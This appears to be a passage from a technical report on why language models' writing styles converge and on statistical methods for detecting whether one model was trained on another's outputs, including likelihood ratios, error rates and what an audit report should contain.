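Models' writing can also become less like human writing in the same ways while remaining distinct from one model to another. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) measured grammatical features that make text hard to read, including strings of nouns, long gaps between related words, and rare word combinations. It used conversations, coding sessions and student-style essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. All nine used more rare word combinations than human writers and more often gave an object or idea a verb that normally needs a living subject, as in "this asymmetry bites".

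To check whether the subject matter forced these choices, the team translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have avoided it while saying nearly the same thing. Rare word combinations became less common for almost all the frontier models in all three settings. The changes were smaller in the essays, perhaps because each essay answered a single prompt instead of continuing a long conversation.

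Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 for density in 19 of 21 comparisons, so a developer can reduce this trait in its next release, just as it can change how often its model uses em dashes.

Clark and colleagues also tested a possible cause. They trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, rewarding correct answers and, in some runs, penalizing long ones. Many sentences had two acceptable forms, such as one with an optional "that" and one without. With neither a length penalty nor a constraint on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour, its preference for the shorter form ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. With any length penalty, every run settled almost entirely on the shorter form.

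Runs that had diverged became alike without learning from each other's text, because they were trained with the same incentive. A constraint on drift made the change more gradual. All the runs started from one small model, and outsiders don't know which penalties the big labs use, so the result shows that this mechanism is possible but not how much of the models' shared style it explains.

### Sameness before post-training

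Post-training is a plausible cause of similarity between models because many developers use similar methods. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the stage at which similarity appears in two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage. The models' answers to most prompts were already similar to each other after supervised fine-tuning, with an average similarity above 0.7. Preference training, in which the model learns from ranked pairs of answers, raised the similarity only modestly, as did a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

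They then tested models that had received no post-training. The models' answers varied when the prompt was a plain request to complete a metaphor. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, the answers were more alike. The table shows each model's most common comparison and its share of 100 answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
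| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The models agree on doubt and language but not on nostalgia, so pretraining seems to give them some shared preferences and some individual ones. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences that pretraining created. However, all three models are recent enough to have trained on web pages written by chatbots, so a preference in the base model may not come from human writing.

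The researchers also argue that fine-tuning can't introduce a new preference. They added one metaphor per topic to about 1,000 training examples. If the model already favoured the metaphor, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, but a single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. However, the model started using the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies. In distillation, a student model may see one of its teacher's habits thousands of times, so this result doesn't rule out that models become alike by learning from each other.

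Other researchers disagree about which training stage matters most, partly because they measure different things. Parikh measured each model's agreement with all the others and found that the largest change came from supervised fine-tuning in three open training pipelines. Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models at each stage. The embedding distance was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 at the end, so it fell by about a third during preference training. Over the same stages, the models grew further apart in their use of headings and of stock openings and closings. The Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so some of the convergence could come from similar data rather than from preference training.

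### Training on one source or several

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared the effects of training on text written by one model, several models or people. They took about 15,000 questions with human-written answers and had models write new answers. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 on answers by a Llama model, on a mixture of answers by four models, or on the human answers.

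Perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, was used to measure how far the fine-tuned copies strayed from the original model. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own answers, 1.26 on those of a copy trained on text by a Llama model, 1.38 on those of a copy trained on a mixture of text from four models, and 2.68 on those of a copy trained on human text. Training on the four-model mixture improved the fine-tuned models' ability to predict human writing, while training on one model's text left it unchanged or made it worse, depending on the size of the fine-tuned model.

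Using several sources therefore seems to protect variety within a model, though much less than human data does. But the single source was always a Llama model, so the comparison also changes whether the student learned from its own model family or from others. Schaffelder and Gatt trained only Llama students, so they couldn't test whether students from different families grow alike. If four companies all trained on the same mixture, each company's model might well become more varied while all four moved toward a common average.

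The proportion of synthetic data should matter too. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on data that was 0% to 50% synthetic. Accuracy on five kinds of task stayed within 3% of the starting level when up to 20% of the data was synthetic, and fell by 8% to 15% beyond 30%. These thresholds are weak evidence about style because the team measured task performance, not writing style. The paper also has errors that make its other claims harder to trust. It describes the best-known research on model collapse as a study of image generators, although that research included language models. It reports a warning sign two to three training rounds before accuracy drops, in an experiment with at most three rounds.

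### Repeated training on model output

Discussions of model collapse usually start with that research, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Liu and Han (2026) write in *Break Step* that Shumailov's team saw repeated phrases within ten generations of retraining a language model on its own text. In theory, each generation adds errors because it learns from a finite sample of the previous one's output. Later theoretical work found that the errors stay bounded if developers keep the original human data in the training set. Most developers add synthetic data to human data rather than replacing it, so rapid collapse is not the most likely outcome for them.

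Liu and Han found that some fast collapse comes from the way researchers generate the text. The widely used program vLLM draws a random number for every possible token and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher sets one random seed for a batch, every text in it gets the same random numbers at each step, so unrelated texts tend to contain the same words in the same positions. Fine-tuning on those texts makes these words more probable. If the fine-tuned model then generates text with the same seed, vLLM picks the same words again, with even larger ratios.

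Researchers retrained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, for three generations under different rules. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. This share started at 0.98 or higher.

| Random seeds | Share unique after three generations |
|---|---|
| One seed for all texts, the same in every generation | 0.15 |
| One seed for all texts, new in each generation | 0.95 |
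| A different seed for each text, the same in every generation | 0.998 |
| A different seed for each text, new in each generation | 0.999 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the seed was both shared and repeated. It also occurred in six other models, and giving each text its own seed prevented it in all seven. Even with separate seeds, the StableLM model that had trained on texts generated with repeated seeds still opened 46% of its texts with the same phrase. Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in the published data of another team's collapse experiment. But separate seeds didn't prevent every kind of decline. Three models became incoherent while their share of unique sequences stayed high, so this score can miss serious damage.

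Even with careful sampling, a short experiment can mislead. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations on 50,000 passages per generation, a process they compared to a language passing from one generation of learners to the next. One of their measures was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so stopping after three generations would have shown an improvement. The decline didn't occur when they trained on only the 70% of passages that another model rated best, but it did when they kept a random 70%.

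Both teams mainly studied models trained on their own text, which narrows each model's output but doesn't necessarily make different models more alike. Two such models should converge only to the extent that they started with the same preferences. To find out whether training on each other's text makes models more alike, researchers would have to train several models that way and measure the distances between them.

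### Separating the causes

Jiang and colleagues suggested that models may be similar because their training data comes from the same sources or contains synthetic text, but couldn't test this because developers keep their training details private. No one has measured how much of the similarity comes from models training on each other's output, from shared human data or from similar preference training. Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining contributes to shared ideas, and Clark and colleagues' results suggest that a shared incentive can produce a shared style.

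The strongest sign that models learn from each other is convergence on a particular model. Common human data and similar incentives should pull most models in roughly the same direction, while learning from one teacher should pull a student toward that teacher more than toward others. An auditor can measure this as

$$E = \big(d_{\text{old},T} - d_{\text{new},T}\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(d_{\text{old},j} - d_{\text{new},j}\big)$$

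where $d_{\text{old},T}$ and $d_{\text{new},T}$ are the distances of a lab's old and new models from the suspected teacher $T$, and the sum covers $K$ other models. In an invented example, a new release is 0.10 closer to Claude than its predecessor was and 0.04 closer to other models on average, so $E$ is 0.06. That excess is a reason to look for a teacher's inherited traces, but it doesn't prove distillation, since both developers may have bought answers from the same supplier or rewarded the same habits.

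Researchers could separate the causes directly with an experiment. They would train pairs of small models from scratch, only on human text written before 2022, so that no chatbot could have influenced the pretraining data. They would then vary what the two models in each pair have in common.

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Both models pretrain on the same human text, or each on separate text | Common human data |
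| Both fine-tune on answers by one teacher, or both on human answers | Learning from the same model |
| Each fine-tunes on a different teacher's answers, or both on human answers | Learning from models in general |
| Both use the same preference data, or each uses different preference data | Similar preference training |

Combining two pretraining conditions, three sources of answers and three preference-training conditions (none, the same or different) would make 18 kinds of pair. The researchers would repeat each with several random seeds and measure variety, distance and separability after every stage.

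The effects might not be additive. If two base models already tend to compare time to a river, a teacher with the same tendency would hardly bring them closer, though it might have a large effect on two models with different tendencies. The estimated contribution of a teacher would then depend on the pretraining data. Small models may also respond differently from large ones, so the experiment would be better evidence of which causes can produce convergence than of how much each has produced in commercial models.

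### Tracking homogenization across releases

Following the trend requires giving every release the same prompts. These should be open-ended, cover several genres and languages, and contain no instructions about style. Qiu and colleagues removed such instructions because "write in bullet points" makes every model look alike. It makes sense to keep some of the prompts private, since a developer could train on the public ones.

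For each new model, the tracker should collect at least 30 answers per prompt. It should save them all, with the model's exact version, the date and the sampling settings, because companies withdraw old models. Parikh planned to collect 80,640 answers but could collect only 78,708, mostly because some models were no longer available when he expanded the set of prompts. Each request needs its own random seed. Otherwise one model's answers will look too repetitive, and two models with the same vocabulary may write the same phrases because they received the same random numbers.

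The tracker can then compute the three quantities separately for ideas, word choice, grammar, layout, and openings and closings. For embeddings, subtracting the average of $D_A$ and $D_B$ from $D_{AB}$ leaves the gap between the models. Two random halves of one model's answers should have a gap of about zero, so any gap between them shows how much noise to expect.

To measure separability, the tracker should train a new classifier for each period, with the same number of candidates, the same amount of text per model, and test prompts not in the training set. An old classifier would lose accuracy on new versions because their habits had changed, even if the models had moved further apart. The candidates should also come from the same families in each period, since one unusual new model can raise the average distance even if the existing models stay the same. If some families release more models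 than others, Patel and colleagues' method of repeatedly drawing one model per family keeps the largest families from dominating.

A human comparison is harder to get. It could come from answers that people wrote to the same kind of prompt before late 2022, or from people writing under supervision. If models and people both compare time to a river in 80% of their answers, the models' agreement isn't a sign that they have converged more than people have.

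The uncertainty in the trend depends more on the number of labs than on the number of comparisons. Patel and colleagues had 273 pairs of models for their creativity test, but many pairs shared a model and all came from 12 providers. A bootstrap that resamples both prompts and model families would give a more realistic interval than one that treats every pair as independent.

When the distance between answers falls but the gap between the models' averages doesn't, the models have become more repetitive but not more alike. When the gap falls and classifiers still improve, as in the numerical example, the models have become both more alike and easier to identify. If the gap closes mainly because other models move toward one lab's models, the tracker can pass the case to an auditor, who can test whether the others were trained on that lab's outputs.

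## What a style match can and cannot prove

When a method points to a teacher, the auditor still has to estimate the probability that the student trained on that teacher's outputs. That probability depends on how often the method is wrong, how common such training is, and what else could make the two models write alike.

### From a positive result to a probability

SCOUT, the text-only method of Jang and colleagues, detected 18 of 19 maths students, or about 95%, and accepted no wrong teacher in the 19 trials without the real one. If its false positive rate is $f$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-f)^{19}$. The highest rate that would still give one 5% of the time is

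$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/19} \approx 0.146$$

so the true rate could be as high as 14.6%, at 95% confidence.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, and 100 of them trained on the suspected teacher's outputs. The method flags 95 of those 100. At a false positive rate of 14.6%, it also flags about 131 of the other 900. Only 95 of the 226 flagged models, or 42%, trained on the teacher's outputs.

The table shows how this probability changes with the false positive rate and with the share of tested models that trained on the teacher's outputs. The detection rate is 95% throughout.

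| False positive rate | One model in ten | Half the models | Nine models in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6% | 42% | 87% | 98% |
| 5% | 68% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The same match can be weak evidence in one case and nearly conclusive in another. An auditor who tests every model on a public leaderboard is probably in the first column or worse. If a provider's logs already show that a company collected the teacher's answers, the last column may be more realistic.

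Showing that the false positive rate is below 1% would take 299 independent trials without an error. Jang and colleagues also ran SCOUT on 19 conversation students and 21 larger maths students, and at its main setting it accepted no wrong teacher for any of them. If all 59 trials were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would fall to about 5%. But the students share three teachers and eight base models, so the trials provide less evidence than 59 independent ones would. Every student had also learned from some teacher, so the trials don't show how often SCOUT would name a teacher for a model that had learned from none.

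The false positive rate also depends on how the auditor sets the threshold. When Rawat and colleagues set DistillDetect's threshold without using any students of the teacher being tested, it detected 13 of 19 students and accepted a wrong teacher for 5 of 19. If one model in ten had trained on the suspected teacher's outputs, a positive result at those rates would be right only 22% of the time.

### Likelihood ratios and known error rates

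Forensic scientists deal with this problem by keeping the strength of the evidence separate from everything else known about a case. As *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) sets out, they compare two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, in the light of the evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The last term is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The expert estimates only this ratio. The judge or jury considers the prior odds, the first term on the right, because they depend on the rest of the case. For SCOUT, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.95/0.146, or about 6.5. Prior odds of 1 to 9 then become 0.72 to 1, which is the 42% probability given above.

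*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes the likelihood ratio framework as the endorsed standard across forensic science. The framework is firmly established for DNA and well validated for comparing voices, but still fairly new for comparing texts. Researchers are working to develop it for texts, for example in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026).

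Forensic scientists don't accept a likelihood ratio as evidence unless it is calibrated, meaning that results with a ratio of 10 turn up ten times as often when the first hypothesis is true as when the second is. An auditor can check this only with many known cases of both kinds. Tests on nineteen innocent student models can't support a claim that a match is a thousand times more likely for a guilty one.

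A small p-value can't replace a likelihood ratio. In the special-character test for o1's influence, Gemma 3 12B had a p-value of about 5 in 100 billion, although it had probably never learned from o1.

Under the *Daubert* standard, from a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a US federal judge deciding whether to admit scientific evidence can consider whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. It would be hard to give a single error rate for a distillation test, because the rate changes with the teacher, the threshold and the candidate pool.

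### Rival explanations for a match

A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations, and the ratio of 6.5 compares training on the named teacher with training on a different one. If a student that had only absorbed the teacher's answers from web pages would test positive half the time, the ratio against that explanation would be 0.95/0.5, or about 2. The auditor therefore has to consider each rival explanation separately.

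| Rival explanation | How it produces a match | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestor | The student and the named teacher come from the same base model | Test the student's own base model, and compare weights if possible |
| Common third teacher | Both models learned from another model | Add that model to the pool, and use a reference checkpoint |
| Model-written web text | The student's pretraining data contained the teacher's answers | Test the student as it was after pretraining and before post-training |
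| Shared prompts or formats | Both developers trained on the same prompts or asked for the same layout | Use new kinds of prompts and strip the formatting |
| Deliberate imitation | Someone rewrote the data to resemble the teacher's text | Look for records of how the developer got the data |
| Missing source | The real teacher isn't in the pool, and the named one is merely the closest | Add plausible models, then remove the named teacher and see whether the method abstains |

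A confident match doesn't rule out that the text came from another model with a shared ancestor, or from a model missing from the candidates. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports a similar problem with image generators. A classifier trained on 17 generators was 95.8% accurate on those, and its confidence scores were fairly good at flagging images from ten others. It did worst on fine-tuned variants of the generators it was trained on, because it confidently attributed their images to a related model.

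Shared teachers are hard to rule out because developers often combine several sources. X-Coder, a public coding model that Rawat and colleagues also tested, was trained on prompts from o3-mini and answers to them from several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model. If such a student resembles another model, it may be because both learned from R1.

Some of the strongest stylistic traces are simple formats. Llama 3.3 70B put numbered step headings in all 200 of the maths answers that Rawat and colleagues checked, about seven per answer. A developer who asked any other model for numbered steps could create data that looks like Llama's. When Jang and colleagues stripped the markup from maths answers, none of Llama's ten most distinctive grammatical patterns remained in its top ten, but nine of Qwen3 8B's did. All 19 maths students still moved toward their real teachers in each of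 24 tests that varied the cleaning and the part of the answer analysed. Formatting therefore doesn't explain the whole signal, though an auditor can't assume this is true for every teacher.

### Why a negative result doesn't clear a model

A negative result is stronger evidence when the method detects more of the suspected teacher's students. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a student did or did not learn from that teacher, and the method has no false positives. If the method detects 95% of the teacher's students, a negative result lowers the probability that this student learned from the teacher from 50% to about 5%. DistillDetect detected only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, and at that rate a negative result lowers the probability only to about 46%.

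A method can also miss distillation even when the teacher is publicly known. Developers trained s1.1-32B on R1's answers, and DistillDetect ranked R1 first on both sets of prompts. The evidence was very strong on one set, but on the other R1's lead was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176, so DistillDetect did not report distillation. Requiring both sets to agree helps prevent false accusations but makes negative results less informative.

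These rates come from students tested soon after distillation. Further training on a second teacher's answers can hide the first teacher. By the end of such training, DistillDetect identified the second teacher in 14 of 18 cases, even with a checkpoint from before either round of distillation. Jang and colleagues conclude that "non-detection does not establish non-use". An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report which teachers the test could have detected, and at what rate.

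### What the scores suggest about QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues applied DistillDetect to three models whose training data is not fully public, with up to ten candidate teachers for each. The last column shows their measure of o1's influence, which was between 0.057 and 0.073 in students known to have learned from o1.

| Model | Reference | Highest-ranked candidates | Special-character gap |
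|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.83 |

The result for QwQ-32B is the strongest, because its reference is an earlier model in the same series, QwQ-32B-Preview. R1 came first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. The release dates also fit. QwQ-32B-Preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, so Alibaba could have trained on R1's answers between its two releases. Rawat and colleagues describe this only as a possibility. Alibaba might instead have used another model that writes like R1. R1's licence allows distillation, so training on its answers would not have broken its terms.

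The result for R1 is harder to interpret because its reference was a base model with 16 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion. In the controlled tests, base models without instruction training were unreliable references. The size of the special-character gap also depends on the reference. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B. R1's gap is about 13 times the largest gap among the known o1 students, but much of the difference could come from the reference.

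Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and GPT-OSS-120B were in the pool but came out after R1, so they can't have been its teachers and are useful only for comparison. If one of them had ranked first, that would have been a sign of a problem with the test. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, before R1, so DeepSeek could have used its answers.

DeepSeek has published more about R1's data than most developers have about theirs. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, trained only on web pages and e-books. DeepSeek accepts that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but denies deliberately including such text in the final phase of pretraining.

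According to the paper, DeepSeek made R1's first reasoning examples by having R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, answer thousands of questions and keeping the correct, readable answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, and a language model used their rewrites as examples to rewrite more. DeepSeek-V3 also refined the text. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", so part of R1's style comes from this rewriting.

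This account could explain some resemblance to OpenAI's models, but the web pages are a less convincing explanation for resemblance to o1, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, only about three months after o1's preview. R1 also trained on data from V3's fine-tuning set, so an auditor would want to know which models wrote that data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of R1's reasoning, notes that few details of R1's exact training data are available.

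An auditor could narrow this down by comparing R1 with V3-Base and R1-Zero, whose weights DeepSeek has published. If V3-Base showed the special-character gap, pretraining would be the likely source. If the gap appeared only in R1, the auditor would look at the fine-tuning data. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

Asking the model who developed it is much less useful. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), R1 answered that OpenAI had developed it when given a prompt designed to get around its normal behaviour. A model trained on many web pages containing ChatGPT's answers could give the same response, so the response is evidence of exposure to OpenAI's text but not of deliberate distillation.

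GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier version to serve as the reference, and Rawat and colleagues included it mainly to show what happens without one. With GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, as the reference, almost any modern reasoning model might look like a teacher. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest, which could mean that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on their outputs, or that it trained GPT-OSS on its own o1, which they may resemble. In the test, o1 ranked low, but the test probably underestimates its influence because OpenAI hides its full reasoning.

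Rawat and colleagues call all three results preliminary and draw no definite conclusions from them. Their tests assume one teacher and one final round of distillation, and these models may have had several of each. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work. An audit of OpenAI or its competitors should disclose such ties, although they don't make the results wrong.

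### Style evidence in actual disputes

No party appears to have used style evidence in a public court case to show that one model had trained on another's outputs, so no court has yet had to decide whether these methods are good enough. Anthropic relied on account records when it accused others of violating its terms of service.

The public argument over Kimi K3 was partly about dates. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news report, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on 1 July 2026 and K3 on 15 July, implying that 15 days was too short to build a frontier model.

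The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs. They don't rule out a last round of fine-tuning on Fable, since DistillDetect could identify a small student's teacher after only 32 examples. Moonshot could also have trained K3 on earlier Claude models. A style match to Claude wouldn't settle which Claude model was used, because the methods are much worse at identifying a model's version than its developer.

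### What an audit report should contain

An auditor's report should let someone else repeat the work and see where it could be wrong. It should include:

- The exact versions of the student and the suspected teacher, the dates of testing, and whether the auditor ran the student's weights or used a service that might forward requests to another model.
- The candidate pool with release dates, and the reason for leaving out any plausible source.
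- The prompts, sampling settings and complete answers.
- The method, its settings and its threshold, all of which the auditor should fix before looking at the student's results.
- The detection and false positive rates on known cases that resemble the disputed one, with the number of trials and the upper limits. Rates for edited text and for each teacher should appear separately.
- The likelihood ratio, and the alternative explanation it refers to. If the report gives a probability that the student trained on the teacher's outputs, it should also state the prior odds behind it.
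- The results with other reasonable settings and pools, including a pool without the named teacher.
- Each rival explanation, with the result of its check or a statement that the auditor didn't check it.
- Evidence from logs, watermarks or documents, in a separate part of the report.
- Who paid for the audit, any ties to the companies involved, and the accused developer's reply.

The main finding should be no stronger than these entries allow. For the SCOUT example, it might read: "A student trained on model A's answers is at least six times as likely to show a match this strong as one trained on another model's answers. The audit did not test whether the student could have picked up A's style from web pages." If the method identifies no teacher, the finding might be: "The test found no evidence of training on model A. It detects about one in seven students of models like A, so this result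 is not evidence that the developer did not use A."
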